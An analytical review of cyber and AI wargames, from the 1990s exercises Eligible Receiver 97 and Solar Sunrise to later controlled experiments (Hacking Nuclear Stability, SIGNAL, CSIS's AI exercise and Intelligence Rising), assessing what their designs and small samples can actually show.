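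According to the brief, the players also wanted to avoid overreacting to a largely hypothetical problem. Some readers, however, treated the scenario's invented incidents as evidence. *Grand Strategy for Information Age National Security* (Kennedy, Lawlor and Nelson 1997), written by three military officers on fellowships at Harvard, sorts the incidents by target and type of weapon. It concludes that this analysis "shows" an enemy could attack essential systems to put public pressure on American leaders. The analysis shows only that RAND's designers had imagined an enemy doing this. The officers also collected reports of real intrusions, which were better evidence.

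### Eligible Receiver 97

From 9 to 13 June 1997, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise that included real intrusions. A few dozen people from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. Most of the defenders had no warning. The military's slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, distinguish simulated attacks on civilian systems from actual attacks on defence networks. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle 2018), a history based on declassified documents, adds a third part involving physical attacks.

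| Target | What people really did | What they only simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids and emergency telephone lines in several American cities | Assessed weaknesses, using public sources | The attacks and their effects |
| Defence networks, including those of Pacific Command and the Pentagon's command centre | Broke into many computers with commonly available hacking tools | The hostile governments behind the attacks |
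| A ship and two satellite tracking stations | Possibly staged a hijacking at sea | Hostage-taking and a wider terrorist campaign |

The entry for the ship is uncertain because Martelle reports a real hijacking by role-players but also says the briefing slides about it describe "entirely fictional events".

The break-ins are the strongest evidence because no umpire had to decide whether they would work. The red team's chief targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, later said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30 per cent of what it could have. *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015) reports that the agency running the military's networks needed months to fully restore its systems.

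The NSA's hackers used ordinary tools, so their success shows that a capable foreign government would not have needed secret ones. It does not show that anyone who downloaded the same software could have done as well, because these hackers were among the most skilled people in the field.

The exercise tested the Pentagon's own networks, and its evidence about the power grid is much weaker. Utilities did not take part, and no power was cut. Based on an assessment of real weaknesses, the planners assumed that attackers could get in through the systems that control power equipment remotely. They did not test whether an attack would work, how far a blackout would spread or how quickly engineers would restore power. A Pentagon spokesman nevertheless said the military had learned that hackers could have a dramatic effect on the grid. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called the country's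 infrastructure "wide open to disruption", which may have been true but was not something the exercise had tested.

It also exposed gaps in organisation. No office coordinated the defence of military networks or dealt with allies and private companies about them. Staff had little ability to detect an attack, and the government made decisions too slowly. Major General Michael Byron of the Marine Corps noted that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from an attack on the country, a distinction that determined whether the police or the military should respond. RAND's players had argued about the same problem in 1995, and now the military's own staff had faced it.

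### A real attack eight months later

In February 1998 someone began breaking into military computers through a well-known weakness in the Solaris operating system. The United States was preparing for possible operations in the Gulf, and officials feared that a hostile state was getting ready for a larger attack. They named the incident Solar Sunrise. On 26 February, after 25 days, the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police later arrested a man who may have coached them.

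The military's slides present this as confirmation of the exercise, and it did confirm the organisational findings. Detection was still poor, legal questions were still open, and nobody could quickly say who was responsible. But the incident also shows how easily officials can overestimate an attacker. The boys damaged no systems or data, and the analysts had thought hackers the most likely explanation and a coordinated strategic attack the worst case. If a president had faced the decisions in RAND's scenario during those 25 days, some advisers might have blamed a government for the work of teenagers.

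### What changed and what faded

Organisers briefed the results of Eligible Receiver to the presidential commission on protecting critical infrastructure, which was writing the Marsh report. The exercise informed the commission's work but could not have prompted it, because President Clinton had already created the commission in July 1996. The commission's task resembled the risk assessment that RAND's players had asked for, but that alone does not show that RAND's exercise led to the commission.

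The effects inside the Pentagon are clearer. According to Martelle, the exercise sped up plans for a scale of alert levels for computer networks, similar to the one for nuclear forces. In December 1998 the department created a joint task force under General John Campbell to defend its networks, which filled one of the gaps the exercise had exposed. Solar Sunrise, which happened in the meantime, probably made approval easier to get.

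Martelle also describes US Cyber Command as a direct descendant of this task force. The command did descend from it organisationally, but began work only in 2010, after a serious intrusion into the military's classified networks in 2008. Sobczak credits the exercise with the Pentagon's appointment of a chief information officer, though in 1996 Congress had already required departments to appoint one. Some of the people who tell the story also have a stake in it. Campbell, Abernethy and the red team's leader, Michael Sare, have all campaigned to declassify the records. They are valuable witnesses because they had access to the events, but their claims about influence are still worth checking against the dates.

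Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thinks the exercise's warning had only a temporary effect. He describes a flurry of activity afterwards, until two conventional wars and other priorities took over. Attention to computer security then rose and fell with the news. The new organisations survived, so Lin's criticism applies mainly to attention and to habits such as using weak passwords.

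Lin also explains how later exercises could hide the problem. When a red team shuts down a large military exercise too quickly, organisers often restart it with limits on what the hackers may do. This makes sense if thousands of troops have come to practise something else. But readers of the after-action report may not learn that the hackers could have ended the exercise on the first morning.

By 2014 the earlier work had little visible influence on professional wargamers. In *Playing the Future*, a review of what cyber wargames have taught him, Curry (2026) recalls that he and the British wargamer Tom Mouat found practically no activity when they began writing about the subject that year. Secrecy may explain some of this, since the military closely guards the details of its exercises. Civilian exercises were also under way by 2015, when RAND held the one-day *Cyber 360 Exercise* to bring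 economic and social concerns into the discussion.

### The expectations of the 1990s and later events

Curry's review covers many of the conflicts that can test the assumptions of the 1990s games, though he does not discuss the games themselves. These conflicts include Russian operations against Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine from 2014. He replays them with technical experts, students and others to see what else the attackers might have done. His general conclusions therefore come partly from games whose rules someone had to write, so the events themselves are firmer evidence.

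RAND's expectation that private companies would be central has held up best. In 2022 Microsoft and other companies helped Ukraine move important government systems to data centres abroad, so that Russia could not cripple the state by destroying a few buildings. This also fits the view of the RAND group that considered the network's spread-out structure a strength. The warning about manipulated information has also held up. Molander and colleagues expected people to use the internet to organise opposition and spread altered video, and Curry now considers information warfare a core part of modern conflict.

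Some cyberattacks did turn out to be cheap, as expected. Anyone with some money can hire a service that floods a website with traffic until it stops working. But Curry thinks that breaking into a particular power company and damaging its equipment can take months or fail altogether. Molander and colleagues put both kinds of attack under "low entry cost", which made the dangerous kind look easier than it was. That kind needs more skilled labour, but AI systems can now do some of this labour, so Curry's estimate may not hold for long.

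Attribution, or finding out who is responsible, remains slow, but it was wrong to think it nearly impossible. Investigators found the Solar Sunrise hackers in less than four weeks, and the American government took about as long to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. In RAND's scenario, however, the second set of decisions comes only ten days after the train crash. An answer after three or four weeks is useful for a prosecution or sanctions, but it would have come too late for those players.

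RAND's scenario differs most from real attacks in the damage done. Its players faced deadly crashes, bank failures and telephone blackouts across the United States within two weeks. Curry's review describes no attack that did comparable damage. In 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. They also tried to disable safety systems, which could have injured workers and destroyed equipment, but their software contained the wrong network addresses. The attackers clearly intended damage nearer to that in RAND's scenario, so their failure is only limited reassurance. But it shows how much can go wrong with such an attack, whereas nearly every attack in the scenario worked.

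As an example of much greater military harm, Curry writes that Russian hackers altered a targeting app used by Ukrainian gunners so that it revealed their positions, and that this contributed to the loss of a large share of Ukraine's artillery. That claim needs caution because CrowdStrike, the security company that first made it, originally put the losses of one type of howitzer at over 80 per cent and later reduced the figure to between 15 and 20 per cent.

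RAND's own researchers had become more sceptical long before Curry's review. RAND's *U.S. Must Focus on Protecting Critical Computer Networks from Cyber Attack* (2009), which announced Martin Libicki's study of cyberwar for the Air Force, still listed electricity, telephones, banking and military command as vulnerable. But in the study, as quoted by Government Technology, Libicki called cyberwar "ill-suited for strategic warfare" because it can bother an enemy but not disarm one. Curry expects cyber weapons to need decades and several major wars before they might become dominant. That forecast cannot be checked yet, and it rests on comparisons with tanks and aircraft, which, unlike software, could not be improved by copying a file.

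RAND's scenario probably also had the order of events backwards. Its attacks grow worse over about two weeks, as the format requires, but Curry finds that the first wave is usually the most intense. Once a conflict begins, defenders change passwords, repair weaknesses and look for hidden software, so an attacker who waits may lose the chance to strike. In the scenario, hackers use backdoors in the switching software to disable the telephones in California and Oregon. Thirteen days later, they use similar backdoors to disable Washington's. Engineers might have failed to close them in time, but the designers do not seem to have given them a chance to try.

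A president who expects attacks to grow slowly may think there is time to find out who is responsible. If the worst attack comes first, the useful decisions are mostly those made in peacetime, such as who is in charge and which systems have backups. The third step of RAND's method covered these decisions, so the resulting recommendations may hold up better than the scenario that led to them.

To represent uncertain technology in a game, Curry recommends cards that describe how a cyber attack would get in, how likely the enemy is to notice, how long the method will keep working and what else it might damage. He prefers these to the "cyber points" used in some British military games, which each side exchanges for a result, such as three points to disable an enemy radar. With the cards, players have to consider whether an attack will fail, and they can stop thinking of cyber weapons as something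 a government stockpiles until it needs them.

Even in an unscripted game, the designers have to decide what effects a cyber attack can have. In a 2025 game about Korea, the North hinted that it could do little more than flood networks with traffic. Its opponents prepared for that and did not look for anything else. The North then activated software it had hidden in South Korean and Japanese military servers, and the umpires improved its dice rolls in battle while its opponents cleaned their computers. The players' failure to search is a believable human mistake that a scripted exercise like RAND's could not have produced. But the game's designers had chosen the size of the advantage that the hidden software gave the North's army.

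## Wargames run as experiments, 2017 to 2024

Researchers can find out how much a cyber weapon changes players' decisions by running the same crisis game many times, giving the weapon to only some teams, and comparing what the teams do.

Jacquelyn Schneider had seen the limits of the older approach when she studied the Naval War College's strategic games of 2011 to 2016, each with 150 to 200 American officials and experts. She writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* that players used cyber operations in much the same way throughout, although the adversary, crisis, players and cyber capabilities differed between games. That variation makes the pattern more believable, but if two games had ended differently, nobody could have said which change was responsible.

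Historical cases can't fill the gap, particularly on deterrence. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that a threat that works leaves no evidence, because the attack never happens.

In an experimental wargame, as in a medical trial, researchers assign players to groups at random, so that experts, hotheads and cautious people are likely to end up in every group. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) adds that researchers should record players' actions automatically where they can and limit their contact with players, who may otherwise pick up what the researchers expect.

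Players at MIT had asked for replays of the same problem in 1965, but the idea took half a century to catch on. Cost is one reason. Another, according to *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021), is that the "guild-like communities" around wargames often resisted the methods of social science. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018) made an early case for running wargames as experiments. The practice is still unusual. A review in War on the Rocks found that most games described as analytic had not run enough control groups or properly tested whether their results could be due to chance.

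### Four versions of one crisis

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one of the first large wargame experiments to find out whether cyber attacks on nuclear command and control, the networks through which leaders receive warnings and send launch orders, would make nuclear war more likely. In much of the earlier literature, scholars expected that a government afraid of losing control of its weapons would be tempted to fire them first. Others thought uncertainty would make governments cautious. A third group worried more that a government overconfident in its own cyber weapon might use it to open a wider attack.

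Between May 2018 and May 2020, 580 people played in 115 teams. They met at universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory, some of them in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and the last sessions were online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 56 per cent had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of Our State and divided up roles such as head of state and minister of defence.

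In the first scenario, Other State, a nuclear-armed neighbour of equal strength, stirs up a revolt in a border region, claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan and ticked its choices from sixteen possible actions on a form. Each player then filled in a survey.

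The teams differed only in what they read on two handouts. They learned from one whether Our State had an "exploit", a way into Other State's nuclear command network. They learned from the other whether Our State's own network had a "vulnerability", the same kind of way in. The researchers randomly assigned teams to have the exploit, the vulnerability, both or neither.

Nobody played Other State, and no umpire decided what happened next. The second scenario began the same way whatever a team had done in the first. As in RAND's "Day After" exercises, this kept the teams' answers comparable, but the players never faced the consequences of their decisions.

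### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Most relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and only a third put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario, 81 per cent of teams went on nuclear alert and 85 per cent launched air attacks, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Cyber attack on nuclear command, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
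|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% (with the group below) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (with the group above) | 0% |

These results go against the theory that frightened governments strike first. No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and no team in any group gave fear of a cyber attack as its reason for using them. In the surveys, 60 per cent of the players with only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

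The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned what strategists call counterforce, destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces before it could use them. Twenty planned to use the cyber attack alone, nineteen planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do without it. One team intended to disable Other State's command network, bomb its nuclear weapons while it could not launch them, retake the lost territory and force Other State to surrender.

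The vulnerability held some teams back from using the exploit, but only in the milder crisis. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the rate of the teams that also had a vulnerability. Once Other State had invaded, the difference disappeared.

### How much five teams can show

The percentages for nuclear use represent very few teams. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* charts the size of each group in the second scenario. Twenty-one per cent of the 24 teams with only an exploit is five teams, and 11 per cent of the 26 teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability is about three. Another 23 teams had only a vulnerability, and 24 had neither.

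If five of 24 teams use nuclear weapons, the true rate for such teams could plausibly be from 9 to 40 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). For three of 26, the range is 4 to 29 per cent. These ranges overlap so much that the experiment can't show whether adding a vulnerability makes a team with an exploit more careful. None of the 47 teams without an exploit used nuclear weapons, but the true rate for such teams could still plausibly be as high as about 8 per cent.

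The comparison between having an exploit and not having one is much stronger. If the exploit made no difference, all eight teams that used nuclear weapons would fall among the 50 with an exploit only about four times in a thousand. However, the overall rate of 9 per cent corresponds to nine of the 97 teams, one more than the figures for the separate groups show. If that ninth team had no exploit, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about twice in a hundred times. The exploit probably mattered in either case, but the evidence would be noticeably weaker.

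To find out whether the gap between 21 and 11 per cent is real, researchers would need far more teams. A standard formula for the number of teams in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.21 and 0.11, the answer is about 207 teams per group. Two groups of that size would need about 2,100 players, more than three times as many as took part in the whole experiment. For a difference half as large, 16 against 11 per cent, each group would need about 730 teams.

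Few organisers could recruit that many people, let alone that many officials, which is one attraction of using language models as players. With human players, researchers can realistically look only for large effects, and they should not treat a small difference that is not statistically significant as evidence of no difference.

### Was it overconfidence?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that the main danger was misplaced confidence in the exploit. The exploit and vulnerability handouts used nearly the same language to describe an attack that would probably work, though for an unknown length of time, and might eventually be traced. Yet teams with an exploit built plans around it, while many teams with a vulnerability proposed to repair it, although they had read that it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit also planned a cyber attack on Other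 State's nuclear command.

However, players who trusted the exploit were not being overconfident, because their handout stated that it had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch. The vulnerability handout was also a little less definite, because it reported what Other State thought its attack could do, and Other State might have been wrong. Some teams that invented an exploit may have ticked the box for attacking nuclear command carelessly, since the form offered it to every team, including those whose handout had just ruled the attack out. But carelessness cannot explain every case, because some of these teams made the attack central to their written plans.

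Many players thought that a cyber attack, being covert, was less likely than an air strike to cause escalation. The game could not test this belief because Other State never responded. It is therefore safer to conclude that the exploit encouraged bolder plans, whether or not the players' confidence in it was misplaced.

### Handing over the launch decision

Some of the teams that feared losing contact with their nuclear forces gave lower-ranking commanders permission to launch, which strategists call predelegation. Others proposed a "dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate even if the leaders could no longer give the order. These teams hoped that Other State would not bother attacking a command network if the weapons could fire without it.

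One team ordered its commanders to retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State about the order. Most teams with an exploit attacked the enemy's command network when the crisis became serious. Against such an opponent, the order could be disastrous, because a cyber attack meant to prevent a nuclear launch would set one off. Every team played alone, so two such teams never met. A live opponent might have shown whether the warning would arrive in time and be believed.

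It is also unclear how common these plans were. Predelegation and automation were not among the sixteen actions on the form, so the evidence comes from what teams happened to write, and Schneider and her colleagues give no count. This is the kind of result Schelling hoped for, because teams came up with an option the designers had not listed. It also matters for proposed agreements to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Several teams gave up human control when they thought someone else could take it away, which suggests when a government might want to break such an agreement.

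### A weapon stronger than any known

Schneider and her colleagues did not think the exploit was realistic. They write that a cyber attack could disable a country's nuclear forces so completely only if its command network were highly centralised and had very few backups. They chose such a strong weapon because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour. If even this weapon had no effect, they could be fairly sure that weaker ones would have none either.

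The exploit did have an effect, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether an ordinary cyber weapon would have one, or how large it would be. In the Naval War College games, where the cyber capabilities were based on real ones of the time, players used them with restraint. The Monkey Cage (2018), a politics blog, reported similar restraint in another early study, in which actors in a crisis tended to turn to military, economic or diplomatic measures first.

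Even the reassuring result about vulnerabilities may not apply to less severe ones, because the pressure to strike first may be greatest at a moderate level of vulnerability rather than rising steadily with it. A government that expects to lose half its missiles by tomorrow may feel that it has to use them today, while one that thinks it has already lost control of them has nothing to fire. Several players said they held back because they doubted they could launch at all, so the extreme vulnerability may have hidden the danger that the researchers were looking for.

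The same applies to AI systems that nobody has built. Suppose a designer gives Blue an AI system that can find all of Red's missile submarines. If Blue's players attack, the designer has learned something about how people act when they believe they have such a system. That is useful because governments act on their beliefs and may overestimate a new system. But the designer hasn't learned whether such a system is possible, or what Blue would do with one that finds half the submarines and sometimes reports one that isn't there. To learn the second, the designer would have to run the game at several levels of accuracy and see where behaviour changes.

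A later series of games, which Schneider describes in *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game*, ran from 2021 to 2023 and varied the structure of the early-warning network as well as cyber vulnerabilities. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), she argued that the structure of a nuclear network determines how vulnerable it is. A country can therefore partly control how effective a cyber weapon would be against it, for example by adding backups.

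### When the unknown is a rival's AI

In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a similar design to study AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players advised Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, over a small country allied with Green. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves, which escalated over three rounds from pressure on Green's ally to limited missile strikes, and then to heavy attacks on Green and its ally that destroyed some of Green's satellites and warning radars.

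One randomly assigned group of players received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government. The other players knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 ranked by forcefulness. Later they recommended military strikes, picked which part of Purple's military network to hit and rated the risk of nuclear war.

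Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. In the third round, however, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional attacks, arguing that they had to "escalate to de-escalate", while those who knew preferred limited strikes. In discussion, the players who knew also wanted to disrupt the AI systems that advised Purple's leaders, hoping to slow the crisis down, while those who did not know preferred to destroy weapons.

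CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which is much more than the exercise can support. Purple's AI never did anything, and Purple made the same scripted moves for both groups. The exercise therefore tested how players act when they lack information about a rival's AI. It did not test what happens when governments rely on AI in a crisis.

The sample was also very small, with about 15 people in each group. If half of one group chose an option, more than 90 per cent of the other would have to choose it for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even this estimate is optimistic, because players in the same room discussed the crisis, so their answers were not independent.

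The one significant result may be a false positive, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. With six independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. It is plausible that ignorance of a rival's AI encourages harsher attacks, and this would be an argument for agreements under which states disclose how their armed forces use AI. But this exercise is only a reason to test the idea properly. CSIS calls for more observations, a wider range of players and more levels of AI capability.

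### SIGNAL

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the US national laboratories built SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), a game with live opponents that could be run hundreds of times. Three people play online for about an hour, on a map that doesn't resemble any real place. They score points by building towns, controlling resources and keeping their own territory. In each of five rounds, they first mark where they might act and lay cards face down. Opponents can see whether a card is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not exactly what it does. They can also threaten each other and make deals in a chat window. A program applies the rules, so no umpire has to judge the results.

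In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to study an old dispute among strategists over whether small nuclear weapons make deterrence more credible or make nuclear war easier to start. In 209 games, two of the three players had only large nuclear weapons, and in 216 others they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

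The smaller weapons made almost no difference. The regression results imply that players used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games with or without them. But the estimate is imprecise even with 425 games. If the rate without the smaller weapons was 73 per cent, the rate with them could plausibly have been from 64 to 81 per cent. Reddie and Goldblum see limited support for the view that smaller weapons make nuclear use more likely, but it comes almost entirely from a survey they ran for comparison.

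In the survey, 208 people read about similar crises and recommended responses. The results imply that about 33 per cent recommended a nuclear weapon when only large ones were available, and about 64 per cent did when smaller ones were also available. The game had found no detectable effect on the same question. One reason for the difference may be that survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and faced no retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only the people who ranked a nuclear option first, the survey effect was no longer significant. A policymaker who had read only the survey might have been much too sure that smaller weapons lead to nuclear use.

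The 73 per cent is not a forecast. Letchford and colleagues deliberately made nuclear attacks cost about as much as other attacks and left players to develop their own norms against them, because a built-in penalty could have biased the result. But leaving out the penalty also biases the result, since a real nuclear attack kills people and makes enemies whether or not the attacker has agreed to any norm. Players also knew which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. Without that round, the rate falls to about 61 per cent when players had only large weapons and 66 per cent when they also had small ones, and the difference is still not significant. Some players ignored the game's goals and tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, provoked other players for fun or used nuclear weapons at random.

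### Volunteers with nothing to lose

Critics of these experiments object that the players are volunteers and that their decisions have no real consequences. A larger sample makes researchers surer that the exploit changed what players did in the game, but not that it would change what a president does. Researchers need different evidence for the second claim, which concerns external validity.

The researchers can reply that an experiment depends on the difference between groups, not on the rate in any one of them. If players without real stakes are more reckless than presidents, they should be more reckless in every group, and the effect of the exploit should still be visible. This explains why the comparison in SIGNAL may be informative even though its players used nuclear weapons so readily. But the reply fails if the lack of stakes changes the effect itself. A player with a special cyber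 weapon and three hours to spend may want to see what it can do, while a real president might leave it alone for fear of starting a war by mistake. The game would then exaggerate the difference that the researchers measured.

There is some evidence that players take the games seriously. Schneider and her colleagues gave the same scenario to people in an online game and in an ordinary survey, then asked questions about it. In the game, 97.5 per cent answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent in the survey. One team removed its head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. This shows that players paid attention and argued, though they may have done so without being afraid.

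The critics also worry about who plays. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues (2019) challenged SIGNAL's designers on this, as they had recruited some players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Reddie and Goldblum answer that other research has found little difference between elites and ordinary people. In their own games, education and national security experience made no significant difference to whether players used nuclear weapons at all, although games with more people from national security were somewhat more likely to include the use of large ones. In the experiment on cyber attacks, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the other 49. These numbers are too small to show that experts are more aggressive, but they don't support the hope that experts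 would be more careful.

None of these people was a head of government, however, and experts playing a game aren't responsible for millions of lives. Researchers can't recreate that responsibility, but they can change other parts of the game and check whether the result holds. If the exploit still led to bolder plans in a game with a live opponent, serving officials as players and a weaker weapon, the result would be harder to attribute to the design of one game.

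## Intelligence Rising and the first games about an AI race, 2018 to 2024

In Intelligence Rising, one of the first games about a race to build advanced AI, each team faces several live rivals, who can lie, bargain, steal research and go to war, whereas players in the experiment on cyber weapons never faced a live opponent. But the designers of Intelligence Rising ran it without control groups, and a single facilitator usually acts as the control team and decides the outcome of most moves.

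The idea came from a three-person role-play in 2017 at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. One of the players was Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The game "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. Over the next two years he and his colleagues ran a free-form version in which players could choose almost any role and try any action. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 players. The organisers asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. About one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought only 10 per cent likely to happen. One game ended in 2035 with 17.1 per cent unemployment, a population mostly content with its basic income, and insiders unable to agree on whether the AGI was safe.

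The designers had trouble finding patterns in games that differed so much, and the results depended on each facilitator's worldview. In the 1950s, RAND's two divisions had disagreed about the same trade-off between fixed rules and free-form play. The team agreed on a compromise at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, with fixed rules for research and free-form adjudication for politics. They moved the game online during the pandemic.

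### How a turn works

In the standard game, four teams play the US and Chinese governments and one large technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard (military) power, soft power, cyber power and budget. It also has some "AI talent", which in later versions stands for researchers, data and compute together.

A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. After negotiating, each team commits to its moves without seeing the others'. According to the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team takes two actions, at least one of which must be public. An action can be anything from passing a law to hacking a rival. The team must also assign all its talent to research or products, and may do so secretly.

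Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries lead to others. The online version has one lane for language and models of the world and another for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. A team that develops a general language model gains talent. The team can then build a text-completion product, which adds to its budget, or an automated propaganda system, which adds to its soft power.

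The facilitator resolves all the moves together. In research, each unit of talent gives a team one six-sided die, and a 5 or 6 is a success. If a project needs only one success, its chance of succeeding with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 33 per cent for one die, 70 per cent for three and 91 per cent for six. For political actions, the facilitator judges what is plausible before rolling. New products cause problems, such as misinformation, that lower a global stability score unless somebody deals with them.

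Transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team wins by developing it safely, or by leading every rival by three points in one of its four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if anyone develops transformative AI without enough safety work. A dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Several teams often develop transformative AI on the last turn, and each rolls separately. If each had an 80 per cent chance of success, all would succeed 64 per cent of the time with two teams and 51 per cent of the time with three.

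### What the facilitators saw

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the observations of three facilitators who ran 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They poached each other's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. They also spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, partly in the hope that someone else would fund it, but left their own safety work until the end. In most games, governments joined the race by giving companies money or contracts, or by forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, governments raced each other directly, which usually required nationalising a company.

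Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. A team that had led for hours could lose its advantage on the last turn because it had not protected its computers. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing, and in a few, someone used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the later games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. These moves slowed AI research but did not stop it.

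Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. Governments often began negotiating near the end, when they had too little time to find terms both sides could accept. If they signed, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification, but they rarely made audits a priority. Usually at least one party with a lot of research capacity cheated, which could lead to cyber attacks or war in the closing minutes.

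The best endings came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. The facilitators came to believe that rival governments often need a promise that whoever wins the race will leave the others independent. Without one, a government that expects to lose control of its future has a reason to attack before the leader wins. This is the most specific arms-control idea from the games, and the reasoning is sound. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games included such a promise or how those games ended, and they admit that nobody knows how to make the winner keep it.

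Relations between companies and governments differed by country. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat at one table and planned together without being told to. American companies usually sided with the US government, but often wanted something in return, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies. When the US government partnered with a company, the company often kept the final decision on deployment and the government provided military protection.

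### How much of this was in the rules

The rules or the facilitator encouraged many of these results.

| What the facilitators saw | What pushed play in that direction |
|---|---|
| Companies race | Teams win separately, and talent gained early brings more dice later |
| Governments respond too late | The designers had companies' products cause problems unless governments act in advance |
| China nationalises companies more easily | An American attempt has to pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts |
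| Parties break agreements | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it wants to cheat |
| American policy is unstable | A dice roll decides an election every two turns |

The results may still be right. American courts can obstruct a nationalisation, so it is sensible to include them. But the designers knew this beforehand, so seeing it happen in 43 games does not make it more certain. Averch and Lavin had the same problem with the escalation in their games.

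Behaviour that the rules did not require is more informative. No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many players already worried about AI safety. Players did sometimes pause research before anyone had reached the top of the technology tree, and those games often went better. Stopping seems easier before transformative AI is within reach, which would be a reason to negotiate limits early.

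Even this result depends partly on the game's design. On the last turn, a team that waited gave up its chance to win and a rival might deploy instead, while a failed gamble caused no real deaths. SIGNAL's players also used nuclear weapons more readily when they knew the game was about to end. Facilitators could test for these effects by hiding which turn is the last or by adding a way for everyone to win together.

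### Whose observations these are

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. For the study, each facilitator listed his observations separately, and the three then grouped them in a discussion led by a fourth author. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

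They also describe most patterns with words such as "often" and "in quite a few games". A reader can't tell whether that means eight games or twenty, or check whether the agreements that failed had weaker verification than those that held. The records contained ratings of eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and espionage, and publishing those ratings, even for 17 games, would have helped.

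Some games took place online, where email distracted players more easily, and others in person. Most had 8 to 12 players, but conference games had 20 to 60. Facilitators differed on how to decide whether an advanced system was safe, which could determine how a game ended. The analysis leaves out games with a "policy tree", a set of governance options that the designers added in 2023, so the finding that governments lack inventive policies may not apply to those games.

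In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. These players knew the subject but tended to share beliefs about it. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Most players came from Europe and North America.

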